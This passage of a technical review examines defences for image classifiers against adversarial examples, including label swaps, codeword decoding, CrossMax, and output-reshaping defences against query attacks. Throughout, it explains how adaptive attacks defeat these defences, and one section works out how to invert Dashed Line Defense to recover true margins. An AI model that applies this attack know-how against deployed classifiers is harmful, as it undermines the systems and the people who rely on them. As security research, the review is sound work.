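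In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) also defeated the noise test, along with twelve other published defences. Most of the original papers had tried attacks designed for their own defences, but Tramèr and colleagues found that those attacks were often too weak, sometimes because they maximised a quantity that could rise without making the attack more likely to succeed. They list this among the problems with the original test of *The Odds are Odd*. Its accuracy figures therefore show what PGD does to the scores, but not that the correction is secure.

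### What the methods need

The runner-up rule uses one set of scores and usually a detector. The table shows what each alternative adds and which baselines its developers used.

| Method | What it needs beyond the scores | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Second attack, Worzyk and Kramer, 2018 | gradients and extra passes through the network | other second attacks |
| Learned logit correction, Li and colleagues, 2019 | training on attacked images | no correction |
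| Noise test, Roth and colleagues, 2019 | clean images for calibration, many noisy copies, and attacked images for the better version | two detection methods and adversarial training |
| Attack towards every class, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2021 | gradients and a separate attack for each class | no other correction method |
| Hedge defence, Wu and colleagues, 2021 | gradients, 20 steps per picture and, for most of its benefit, an adversarially trained network | random noise and no defence |
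| Second attack, Morimoto and colleagues, 2026 | gradients and extra passes until the label changes | Kao and colleagues' method, image transformations and a noise vote |

Of the more elaborate methods, only the learned corrector can run on a single set of scores, and it has to be trained for the attack it will face. A second attack needs no such training, but its best results come from images on which the runner-up should also be right. Extra passes through the network can help, since the first new label was right more often than the runner-up in Gupte and colleagues' tests. Those tests don't show how much a gradient-based second attack would add.

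## What can an attacker who knows the rule do?

To an attacker who knows the defence, the network, trigger and swap together are just another classifier, which takes a picture and returns one label. The attacker only has to find a nearby picture that gets a wrong label. With a triggered runner-up rule, this can happen in three ways:

- The top class is wrong and the trigger doesn't fire, so the wrong label stands.
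- The trigger fires but the true class is third or lower, so the swap replaces one wrong label with another.
- The trigger fires on a picture whose top class is right, so the swap itself causes the error.

The third is easy to overlook because an experiment that attacks the undefended network and then applies the rule keeps only pictures whose top class is already wrong.

### A trigger that halves the robustness

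In the earlier three-class example, a perturbation of size t produces logits of 5 − t for A (the true class), 3 + t for B and 1 + 1.5t for C. Suppose the defender swaps the top two classes whenever the margin is below 1.

| t | Top class | Runner-up | Trigger fires | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | A | B | no | A (right) |
| 0.5 to 1 | A | B | yes | B (wrong) |
| 1 to 1.5 | B | A | yes | A (right) |
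| 1.5 to 2 | B | A, then C | no | B (wrong) |
| 2 to 4 | B | C | yes | C (wrong) |

The defence halves the perturbation the attacker needs for this picture, from just over 1 to just over 0.5, because A's lead has then fallen below 1 logit and the swap returns B. The defence does recover A for perturbations between 1 and 1.5, but at 1.5 B leads by a full logit, so the swap no longer triggers and the classifier returns the wrong label.

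If the original margin is M, the threshold is m and the margin shrinks at a steady rate, the first error comes after a fraction 1 − m/M of the original distance to the boundary. With a threshold of 1, this trigger would reduce the robustness of a picture with a margin of 5 by only a fifth, while a picture with a margin below 1 gets a wrong label even without an attack. A lower threshold does less damage but also recovers less. For a picture with a margin of 2, a threshold of 0.2 delays the first error to 0.9 of the original distance, but the rule then recovers A only between 1 and 1.1 times that distance.

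The example also shows how a standard attack can make the defence look better than it is. Raising the cross-entropy loss moves the picture from t = 0.75 to t = 1.25, which turns a successful attack into a failed one. Tramèr and colleagues therefore recommend "consistent" losses, for which a higher value always means a stronger attack.

One defence that Tramèr et al. examined, *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, has a separate detector for each class and checks the network's answer with the detector for the class it chose. The original attack raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors, although only the chosen class's detector mattered. Tramèr et al. instead targeted each wrong class in turn and kept the best result, which cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. An attacker could also target each wrong class in turn against the runner-up rule, since the rule outputs a given class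 only if that class ranks first and the trigger doesn't fire, or ranks second and the trigger does.

### Which triggers have this weakness

Triggers that don't depend on the margin can also reduce robustness. Consider the nearest point to a correctly classified picture at which the true class ties with another class. If the trigger fires at that point and keeps firing under very small changes to the picture, it also fires just before the tie, where the true class still leads. The swap then causes an error closer to the original picture than any error of the undefended network. If the trigger doesn't fire around that point, the wrong class takes the lead just past it and the defence returns that class.

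Either way, the smallest perturbation that causes an error is no larger than before. This holds for any threshold on a score that changes continuously with the picture, such as the margin, the top class's probability or the output of a neural detector, unless the score at the tie equals the threshold. It should also hold for A2D, the detector that counts attack steps, because a picture very close to the boundary takes few steps to relabel from either side. Only pictures that the network already misclassified can gain robustness from such a trigger.

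A trigger that depends on the predicted label can escape this argument, because the label changes exactly at the boundary. If the defender swaps when B leads A by less than 1, but never when A leads B, the picture in the example is safe up to t = 1.5. But this has the same effect as subtracting 1 from B's logit before comparing it with A. A picture of B that starts 2 logits ahead of A now gets the wrong label once its lead falls below 1, so pictures of B lose as much margin as pictures of A gain. A suspect list is the extreme case, since it protects other classes but sacrifices every picture in a listed one.

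### Keeping the trigger from firing

An attacker who doesn't want to rely on false alarms can look for a misclassified image that doesn't set off the trigger. A C&W attack with κ set to the threshold is enough to evade the margin trigger. Better detectors check for more than a small margin. Tramèr and colleagues point out that most existing attacks are easy to detect because they either stop unusually close to the boundary, as attacks such as C&W do, or make the network unusually confident, as attacks such as PGD do. But an adaptive attacker can aim for the range in between, where ordinary pictures lie.

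Tramèr et al. demonstrated this on *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, a 2019 detector with two checks. The first flags a picture if random noise changes the network's probabilities too much, which catches pictures near the decision boundary. The second flags a picture if an attack needs too many steps to change its label, which catches pictures far from the boundary. Tramèr et al. made a high-confidence adversarial picture, then searched along the straight line between it and the original. If a picture passed the noise check but was too far from the boundary, they moved it towards the original, and if it was too close, they moved it away from the original. They often found a picture that passed both checks. The attack that defeated *The Odds are Odd* also made adversarial pictures resemble ordinary ones.

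Sometimes the attacker can almost ignore the detector. Another of the thirteen defences combined a generative classifier with a check for unusual class probabilities. An attack aimed only at the classifier cut its accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the detector flagged only 20% of the adversarial pictures on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. A runner-up rule triggered by this detector would have left most of the wrong labels unchanged.

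### Pushing the true class below second place

If the true class is ranked third or lower, the swap fails whether or not the trigger fires. Minimum-size attacks such as kFool, the top-k version of DeepFool, need larger perturbations to push it that low. Tursynbek and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks required even larger ones.

kFool stops as soon as it succeeds, so it leaves the true class only just outside the top k. With k = 3 on MNIST, the true class was outside the top three for 99.88% of the digits but outside the top five for only 9.35%. It was therefore fourth or fifth for about 90%. A defender who knew that the attacker had used k = 3 might do well by returning the fourth class, but the attacker could respond by choosing a larger k.

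A fixed-budget attacker can push the true class down without a larger budget, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, showed by changing only the loss. Their "relative cross-entropy" is the cross-entropy for the true class minus the average cross-entropy over all classes. The softmax terms cancel, which leaves the average logit minus the true class's logit:

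(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_K) / K − z_true

They illustrate the difference with three classes. The true class has a logit of 1, and the other two have logits of 0.2 and −1.2. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each logit up or down.

| Loss | True class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Relative cross-entropy | −0.66 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

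The C&W loss raises the score of only the highest-scoring wrong class, and cross-entropy mostly raises that class too. The new loss raises the scores of both wrong classes equally, so both are likely to end up above the true class.

They then attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures, using 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack changed every predicted label with all three losses. The true class's average rank after the attack was 391 out of 1,000 with the C&W loss, 753 with cross-entropy and 1,000 with relative cross-entropy, so relative cross-entropy put the true class last essentially every time. No rule that returns a class near the top of the ranking could recover the true class of these pictures.

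The effect partly carries over to networks that the attacker has never seen. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested DenseNet-121 on adversarial images made for ResNet-50, and the true class's average rank was 72 with the new loss and 34 with cross-entropy. Adding three techniques that help attacks transfer raised the average rank with the new loss to 483. These averages don't show how often the true class ranked second, but they suggest that a transfer attacker could often defeat the swap too.

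Seeing the returned probabilities may also be enough. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses only those probabilities to push the true class out of the top K. The attack has succeeded once the Kth most probable wrong class has a higher probability than the true class, since at least K wrong classes then outrank the true one. With K = 2, the runner-up rule can't recover the true class.

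### Choosing the order of the top classes

An attacker who wants the system to return a particular wrong label may not know whether the trigger will fire. In that case, making the classifier rank that label first is not enough, because the swap might return a different label, possibly the true class.

Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, introduced attacks that control which classes appear in the top k and in what order. They were partly motivated by the concern that ordinary attacks may not push the true class far down the ranking. On ResNet-50, a targeted C&W attack with a long search for small perturbations always ranked its target first, but the true class was still in the top three for 71.9% of images, with an average rank of 2.6. With a much shorter search, the perturbations were larger and the true class had an average rank of 20.4.

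They first extended the C&W loss. For each place in the chosen order, the new loss adds a penalty if any class that should rank lower has a higher logit than the class chosen for that place. The loss is zero only when the k chosen classes rank at the top in that order.

Their second method, adversarial distillation, specifies a probability for every class. The first chosen class gets a logit of 10, the second 9.7, the third 9.4 and so on. The remaining classes get logits close to zero, or slightly different ones if their names are related to the chosen classes. The attack then changes the picture until the network's probabilities are close to these. The gap of 0.3 between the first two logits would set off the margin trigger in the example, and the swap would return the attacker's second choice. An attacker could avoid the trigger by specifying a larger gap.

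With five random target classes and a long search, both methods put all five in the right order for every picture. With adversarial distillation, the average L2 size of the perturbation was 1.35, compared with 0.47 for a single target. Changing every pixel value by 1/255 gives a larger size, 1.5. Ordering the five wrong classes with the highest original scores took only 0.65. The runner-up rule requires an attacker to choose only two classes, which should be easier still.

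Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, treat the order as a set of inequalities. If there are five classes and the attacker wants class 2 first, class 3 second and class 1 third, the logits must satisfy

z_2 > z_3, z_3 > z_1, z_1 > z_4, z_1 > z_5

The last layer of the network computes the logits as weighted sums of a list of features. QuadAttacK finds the smallest change to those features that satisfies every inequality, adjusts the picture to bring its features closer to that result, and repeats. The inequalities include a minimum gap of 0.2. Requiring a gap of at least 1 between the first two classes would stop the margin trigger from firing, so the attacker could avoid the trigger and set the ranking in the same calculation.

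With 60 steps, QuadAttacK made ResNet-50 rank ten random classes in the chosen order for 99.8% of pictures, while adversarial distillation did so for 10%. With 20 classes, QuadAttacK succeeded 25% of the time on ResNet-50 and 92% on DenseNet-121. In one example, four networks ranked the same 20 unrelated classes above the true one for a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, starting with "sea cucumber", "barrow" and "odometer".

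Rules other than swapping the first two classes are also vulnerable. A rule might return the third class, vote among the top five or look up the most likely original class for each wrong label. If its answer depends only on the order of the first few classes, an attacker who controls that order can choose one that makes the answer wrong. A trigger that checks for implausible rankings is vulnerable too because, as Paniagua and colleagues note, an attacker can choose classes that make sense together, such as "moderate", "low" and "minimal" for a patient whose cancer risk is very high.

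These experiments attacked ordinary networks. A network that resists adversarial examples might keep an attacker from imposing an order within the budget, but the network would provide that protection, not the rule.

### Swapping at random

The defender could make the attack less certain to succeed by swapping only with probability q when the trigger fires. The system then returns the true class with probability 1 − q if it is ranked first and q if it is ranked second. An attacker who can choose between these cases will pick the one with the lower probability, so the defender can guarantee at most a 50% chance of a correct answer, by setting q to one half.

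In the three-class example, a perturbation just over 0.5 would then cause an error half the time instead of every time. From t = 1.5 onwards, the attacker would still always succeed. If the system makes a new random choice each time and one error is enough, submitting the same picture five times raises the chance of success from 50% to 97%. Tramèr and colleagues noticed a similar problem in the generative classifier, which misclassified even unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time because of its randomness. An attacker could resubmit a picture until the classifier got it wrong.

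Randomness can also make gradients unreliable, so a standard attack may fail even when the defence is weak. Attackers usually respond by averaging the gradient over many random choices, which targets the defence's average behaviour. ME-Net randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the picture. With a standard network, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35% under an attack that didn't average and 15% under one that averaged over 40 random choices. Tramèr et al. also attacked Mixup Inference, which blends the input with random other pictures and averages the results. Its reported accuracy was about 57% under an adaptive attack, but fell to 43.9% when the attack included the blending, close to the 42.5% reported for the same network without the defence.

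Choosing randomly between the top two classes cannot help when the true class ranks third. Adding random noise to the picture can raise the true class's rank, but not necessarily by enough. When Zhang, Benz and colleagues added noise to their adversarial pictures, the true class's average rank improved from 1,000 to 201 for attacks using relative cross-entropy loss, and from 753 to 71 for those using ordinary cross-entropy loss.

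Some random defences offer guarantees. Randomised smoothing trains a network on noisy pictures and combines its predictions on many noisy copies of the input, often about 1,000. This can give a probabilistic guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size changes the answer. The guarantee depends on how consistently the network classifies the noisy copies, so tossing a coin between two labels for a single copy provides nothing comparable.

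### Giving each class a codeword

Other defences turn the network's outputs into a class in more elaborate ways than a swap. Verma and Swami's *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proposed giving each class a codeword instead of the usual single output. The network is trained to produce the codeword, and the system returns the class whose codeword best matches the outputs.

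Suppose there are four outputs between −1 and 1, and the codewords are:

| Class | Codeword | Match with (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, −0.2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 2.2 | 50% |
| dog | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1.0 | 23% |
| fox | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 1.2 | 27% |
| truck | +1, −1, −1, +1 | −0.8, counted as 0 | 0% |

To get the match, the system multiplies each output by the corresponding number in the codeword and adds the results. It then divides each match by the total to get a probability.

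Error-correcting codes work best when codewords differ in many places, so that a few errors don't turn one into another. The usual encoding has a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else, so any two codewords differ in only two places. The codewords in the four-output example also differ in only two places, but those in the longer codes that Verma and Swami used differ in half their places, or 16 out of 32. They argued that an attacker would have to change many outputs at once. They also divided the outputs among separate networks to make errors in different outputs less likely to occur together.

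Their second argument was about confidence. Softmax gives two classes similar probabilities only when their logits are nearly equal, so a small change in the logits can shift nearly all the probability from one class to the other. Their decoder has a much wider region of uncertainty, and they expected an attacker to need a larger perturbation to cross it.

Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the defence reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier would then give every picture the same label, which could be right for at most one of the ten classes.

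The original attack could fail even when adversarial examples existed nearby, because its gradients were numerically unstable. The instability arose because the system squeezed the networks' outputs into a fixed range, took logarithms and applied softmax, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm. For their attack, Tramèr et al. removed the unnecessary steps and used the C&W loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20% at a budget of 0.031. Targeting each wrong class from five random starting points reduced it to below 5%, compared with the 57% originally reported.

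A related defence, *Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy*, assigns each class a fixed point and returns the class whose point is closest to the network's features. Standard attacks left it with 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr et al. moved the features directly towards each wrong class's point and reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. In both cases, the attack became simpler once it targeted the quantity that determined the label.

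Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences and offered to share their code or adversarial examples. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues add that the ideas behind the defences may still have some merit, but that showing this would require stronger adaptive tests.

### CrossMax

*Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, stacks noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and takes predictions from several layers of the network. Its CrossMax rule combines the layers' logits in three steps:

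1. In each layer, subtract the highest logit from all the logits, so that the layer's top class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract its highest score in any layer from its scores in all the layers.
3. For each class, take the kth-highest score across the layers. The released code uses k = 3.

The system returns the class with the highest final score. The following example has only three layers and uses k = 2. An attack has badly fooled the third layer:

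| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Average | 3.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The average puts dog first because of a single extreme logit. CrossMax returns cat because it limits the influence of any one layer. It protects better than a swap because an attacker has to fool several layers to change the answer.

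Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that CrossMax also interfered with the gradients. They replaced CrossMax with an average of the layers' logits, attacked that version, and tested the resulting pictures on the real defence. This worked much better than attacking CrossMax directly. Tramèr and colleagues had used a similar method against EMPIR, which takes a majority vote among three networks. They attacked the average of the networks' probabilities and reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

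The table shows accuracy on 100 test pictures from each dataset at a budget of 8/255, averaged over ten runs. From the fourth row on, each attack adds to the one in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
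| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with a second one reduced accuracy slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%. Most of the apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the weakness of the original attack. The defence may still have a little robustness, though 11% here means only about 11 of 100 pictures. The tests used networks trained with the official code, because the larger and adversarially trained versions used for some of the original results had not been released.

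One argument for the defence was that attacks on it produced recognisable features of the target class, such as those of a cat, as attacks on robust networks often do. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that some of their successful perturbations also showed such features, so their presence does not guarantee robustness.

Fort found a serious error in the first version of the evaluation. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage limited the perturbation relative to the previous stage's result instead of the original picture, so the final perturbations could be ten times as large as the defence allowed. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues corrected the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

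## Do changed outputs stop attackers who can only query the model?

Changed outputs stop some attackers who can only query the model. A defence that reshapes the returned probabilities can badly mislead an attacker who relies on them, at least until the attacker changes tactics. It has no effect on an attacker who looks only at labels, or on one who makes an adversarial image on another model and sends it once. Swapping the label hinders a search even less than reshaping the probabilities does.

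### How a score-query attack searches

An attacker without gradients can still learn from the returned probabilities whether a change to the picture helped. Most of these attacks track the margin loss:

L = z_true − (highest logit among the other classes)

L is positive while the network classifies the image correctly and negative once the attack has succeeded. An attacker who sees only probabilities can calculate L from the ratio of the two classes' probabilities.

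The Square attack, which most of the tests below use, changes random square patches of the picture. It keeps a change if L falls and discards it otherwise. For the cat picture from the first example, where L starts at 1.0, the attack would keep a patch that lowers L to 0.8, then discard one that raises it to 0.9. Other attacks estimate the gradient by adding small random perturbations and measuring how much L changes with each.

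In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested the Square attack on a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack cut accuracy to 39.38% within 100 queries per image and to 0.09% within 2,500.

The attacker mainly needs to know whether L rose or fell. A defence can therefore mislead the attacker by reporting a false L while still returning the network's own top class.

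### Spoiling a stolen copy

The earliest of these defences dealt with a different use of the probabilities. In *The best defense is a good offense*, the attacker trains a copy of the network on its answers, attacks the copy with FGSM and sends the results to the original. The defence moves each returned probability up or down by a small amount ε:

y* = y + ε × sign(∇_y ‖∇_θ c‖)

Here y is the list of probabilities, c is the training loss and θ is the network's weights. The gradient ∇_θ c determines how far each training step moves the weights, and it normally shrinks as the copy improves. The signs in the formula make the gradient larger, so the copy's training steps overshoot. The defender can't see the copy, so they use the original network in its place.

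In the MNIST test, the attacker started with 150 labelled digits and used new queries to double the set six times, to 9,600. After the first 150 digits, most copies were more than 60% accurate, but training on the altered probabilities left them little better than guessing. Adversarial digits made using these copies barely reduced the original network's accuracy. An ε of 0.003 could be enough, and the top label stayed the same for about 99.9% of digits.

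The paper includes no test against a thief who adapts to the defence. According to a footnote, such a thief could ignore the probabilities and train on labels alone, which takes more queries. The altered values also don't add up to 1, and clipping and rescaling them removed the effect. The defender has to rescale them more carefully, or the thief could clip and rescale them to undo the defence. Even if the defence prevented copying, that alone wouldn't stop the Square attack, which doesn't need a copy of the model.

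### Reversing the slope

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) makes the loss appear to rise as the attacker gets closer to success. It divides the possible values of L into intervals of length τ and reflects L about the middle of its interval:

a = (⌊L/τ⌋ + ½) × τ

L′ = a − (L − a)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With τ = 6, true margins of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The defence then adjusts the logits in 100 small steps until their margin is close to L′. The same steps bring the top probability closer to the network's actual accuracy at that level of confidence, so honest users get slightly more accurate confidence scores.

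Chen and colleagues compared AAA with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy after 2,500 queries per image. The first three attacks search at random and the last two estimate gradients.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 87.02% | 94.84% |
| Square | 0.09% | 67.44% | 80.59% |
| SignHunter | 0.04% | 66.79% | 76.71% |
| SimBA | 3.95% | 75.85% | 83.36% |
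| NES | 12.24% | 81.01% | 85.95% |
| Bandits | 41.03% | 76.25% | 78.36% |

An attacker who suspects that the slope is reversed can look for a higher loss instead. When Chen and colleagues adapted the Square attack in this way, accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They therefore designed a second version of the defence, in which L′ follows a sine-like curve that slopes the wrong way in only about half of each interval. Accuracy under the adapted attack was 76.41% with this version. However, they tried these adaptive attacks with only 100 queries, and argued that real attackers would struggle to work out which defence they faced.

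Two papers from 2026 defeated the sine version with almost the same trick. The attacker alternates between going down and up the curve to escape both its valleys and its peaks. The Pendulum attack in *Random Logit Scaling* reverses direction after a set number of consecutive failed attempts, so the attacker doesn't need to identify the defence. With that number set to ten, it raised the Square attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.80% to 81.42%. Successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115, so the defence still slowed them.

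### Breaking up the curve

*Dashed Line Defense* (DLD), from February 2026, found the same weakness and blamed the smoothness of the curve. Its own curve jumps between two branches. Let b be the bottom of the interval that contains L, and let u = L − b. The reported margin is then one of these:

upper branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)u

lower branch: b + hτ − hu

The tests used τ = 6 and h = 0.3, with the branch changing every 0.12 logits. Here are four nearby margins:

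| True margin | Branch | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | upper | 3.83 |
| 2.8 | lower | 0.96 |
| 2.7 | upper | 3.69 |
| 2.6 | lower | 1.02 |

An attacker who lowers the margin from 2.9 to 2.8 sees a large improvement and accepts the change. Every smaller margin in the interval now looks worse, so the search stalls unless a single change moves the image into the next interval. An attacker who looks for higher values gets stuck on the upper branch instead.

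The table shows the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 under four versions of the Square attack. The experiment used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. None of the defences in the table changed the label of any clean picture.

| Search tactic | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
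| Accept half of the worse results | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Alternate directions | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |

Simulated annealing, a search that accepts worse results less often as it goes on, did the most damage to DLD. But it was a weak attack, since it left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy. DLD raised that by less than three percentage points.

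An attacker who knows τ and h should do much better by recovering the true margins directly. Within each interval, the lower branch never rises above b + hτ and the upper branch never falls below it, so the attacker can tell which branch a reported margin came from and undo the formula. When b + hτ is 1.8, a reported 3.83 comes from the upper branch, so the true margin is (3.83 − 1.8) / 0.7 = 2.9. A reported 0.96 comes from the lower branch, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.96) / 0.3 = 2.8. With the true margins, the standard Square attack should do about as well as it did with no defence. None of the four tactics included this step. The linear version of AAA has the same flaw, because reflecting L′ a second time gives back L, at least approximately. The sine version is harder to undo, since several true margins can produce the same reported one.

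*Dashed Line Defense* rejects choosing the branch at random, because an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared. The paper says this would take five queries on average if both branches were equally likely, but the correct figure is three.

*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a random positive number, which changes L but keeps the ranking. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, it cut the Square attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 100% to 43.05%, with no loss of accuracy. Averaging ten outputs per image helped the attacker only a little. However, an attacker who sees the scaled logits could cancel the random factor by tracking a ratio such as (z_1 − z_2) / (z_1 − z_3).

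### Pointing the gradient elsewhere

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, criticise both approaches. Attackers can average away randomness, and AAA changes the slope of the loss without checking which direction in the picture the attacker will then follow. Their Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), published in October 2026, tries to choose that direction:

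1. Compute the logits and the Jacobian J, which gives the rate at which each logit changes with each pixel value.
2. Compute the target direction −JᵀJ∇_z f, where f is the gap between the top two probabilities and ∇_z f is its gradient with respect to the logits.
3. Search for altered probabilities whose own gap has a gradient close to that target, while limiting the total change in the probabilities to 0.5.
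4. Rescale the result to add up to 1, and restore the original top class if it has changed.

To save time on ImageNet, the search in step 3 changes only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities. The defence still adds about 15% to the running time, and it needs access to the network's gradients, which AAA and DLD do not need.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with at most 1,000 queries.

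| Attack | No defence | Random logit scaling | AAA, sine | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, L-infinity | 99.38% | 47.31% | 43.41% | 30.71% |
| Square, L2 | 87.76% | 12.76% | 9.77% | 4.15% |
| SignHunter | 98.97% | 21.06% | 32.09% | 14.53% |
| Bandits, L-infinity | 98.03% | 25.11% | 38.08% | 28.12% |

GCD didn't reduce clean accuracy. It did worse than AAA on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network with a different architecture, where the L-infinity Square attack succeeded 33.83% of the time against GCD and 26.74% against AAA. GCD also distorts the probabilities more. On ImageNet, its changes added up to an average of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for AAA.

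The explanation for GCD's results is less convincing than the results themselves. During Square attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction implied by GCD's answers differed from the true one by about 25° to 28° on average, compared with 8° to 10° for AAA. Only an angle above 90° would point the attacker backwards. Javeri and colleagues derive a formula for how often a random search makes the wrong decision, which for very small steps is the angle divided by 180°. At 28° that is only about 16%, so something else probably contributes to the drop in the attack's success.

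Javeri and colleagues tested GCD on ViT-B/16 against two adaptive tactics. Averaging ten answers succeeded 24.04% of the time, and Pendulum succeeded 30.12% of the time, compared with 40.53% against AAA. Both tactics did worse against GCD than the ordinary attack, which succeeded 33.83% of the time. Researchers developed these tactics against other defences, and averaging can't help against a defence that always gives the same answer. An attack designed for GCD might do much better. Javeri and colleagues did not compare GCD with DLD.

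### Ignoring the scores

AAA, DLD and GCD aim to return the same labels as the undefended network, so HopSkipJump and other label-query attacks work as well as before. Chen and colleagues set these attacks aside as too slow, but their results suggest that whether they are too slow depends on the number of queries allowed. They report results for RamBo, a label-query attack, after 2,500 queries on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, and AAA should barely change those results.

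| L2 budget | Accuracy under RamBo | Accuracy with AAA under the Square attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.74% | 90.01% |
| 1.5 | 94.10% | 82.38% |
| 2.0 | 69.50% | 72.99% |
| 2.5 | 10.38% | 63.46% |

At a budget of 2.0 or more, an attacker facing AAA would do better to ignore the scores.

Label-preserving defences also do nothing against an adversarial image made on another network and sent once, because there is no search to mislead. The runner-up rule could correct such an image if the true class came second. But a transfer attacker has good reason to push the image well past the other network's boundary, because an image that only just crosses it may not cross this network's.

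### Adding noise to uncertain answers

A defence has to change some labels to interfere with a label-query attack. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) adds small noise to every output, which rarely changes a label. In *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Aithal and Li (2022) add much larger noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only when the top probability is below a threshold θ. They add it independently to each class's probability and return the class with the highest resulting value.

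With ten classes, adding noise to the probabilities often just swaps the top two at random. If they are 0.50 and 0.45, the noise reverses them about 36% of the time, and the other classes are too far behind to matter. With 1,000 classes, the largest noise value is usually above 0.3, so a class unrelated to the picture can come first.

The noise slows HopSkipJump, which averages labels from around the boundary. If 36% of the labels are wrong, the attack needs about 13 times as many queries for the same precision. At probabilities of 0.49 and 0.48, it needs about 300 times as many.

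The table shows success rates for targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures.

| Attack | Uses | No defence | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | labels | 100% | 34% | 0% |
| Sign-OPT | labels | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| NES, query-limited | scores | 100% | 69% | 8% |
| SimBA | scores | 96.5% | 6% | 2% |

On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump still succeeded 7% of the time at θ = 0.7. Untargeted attacks were harder to stop. On ImageNet, SimBA succeeded 96% of the time at θ = 0.3 but never at θ = 0.4. The Square attack succeeded 38% of the time at θ = 0.3 and 30% at θ = 0.4.

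Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points at θ = 0.3, by 2.0 at 0.4 and by 3.5 at 0.6. There was almost no loss on MNIST, or on CIFAR-10 with a strong network. ImageNet accuracy fell because a well-calibrated network is right about 30% of the time when its top probability is 0.3, so noise can change some correct answers. Aithal and Li had predicted from a simple model that the network would almost never be right on ImageNet pictures with a top probability below 0.32, which implied that noise on those pictures would barely reduce accuracy.

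The adaptive tests changed only the attacks' step size and query limit. Raising the limit from 10,000 to 10 billion made little difference, but the attacks are very unlikely to have used all 10 billion queries, which would take nearly four months per image at 1,000 queries a second.

They did not test an attacker who sends the same image several times. On ImageNet, such an attacker could follow the 0.3 threshold on top probability instead of the decision boundary. An image just above the threshold always gets the same label, while one just below it keeps that label less than half the time. A few repeats would usually show which side of the threshold an image was on, and the resulting adversarial image would have a high enough top probability to avoid the noise.

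*Random Logit Scaling* retested a version that adds noise to the logits, allowing attacks up to 10,000 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The Square attack succeeded 66.19% of the time on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 87.78% on ImageNet, where the noise lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, averaging ten answers raised the success rate from 56.51% to 69.91%. The noise and budgets differed from Aithal and Li's, but the near-zero success rates they reported clearly don't hold in general.

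### What a fixed swap does to a search

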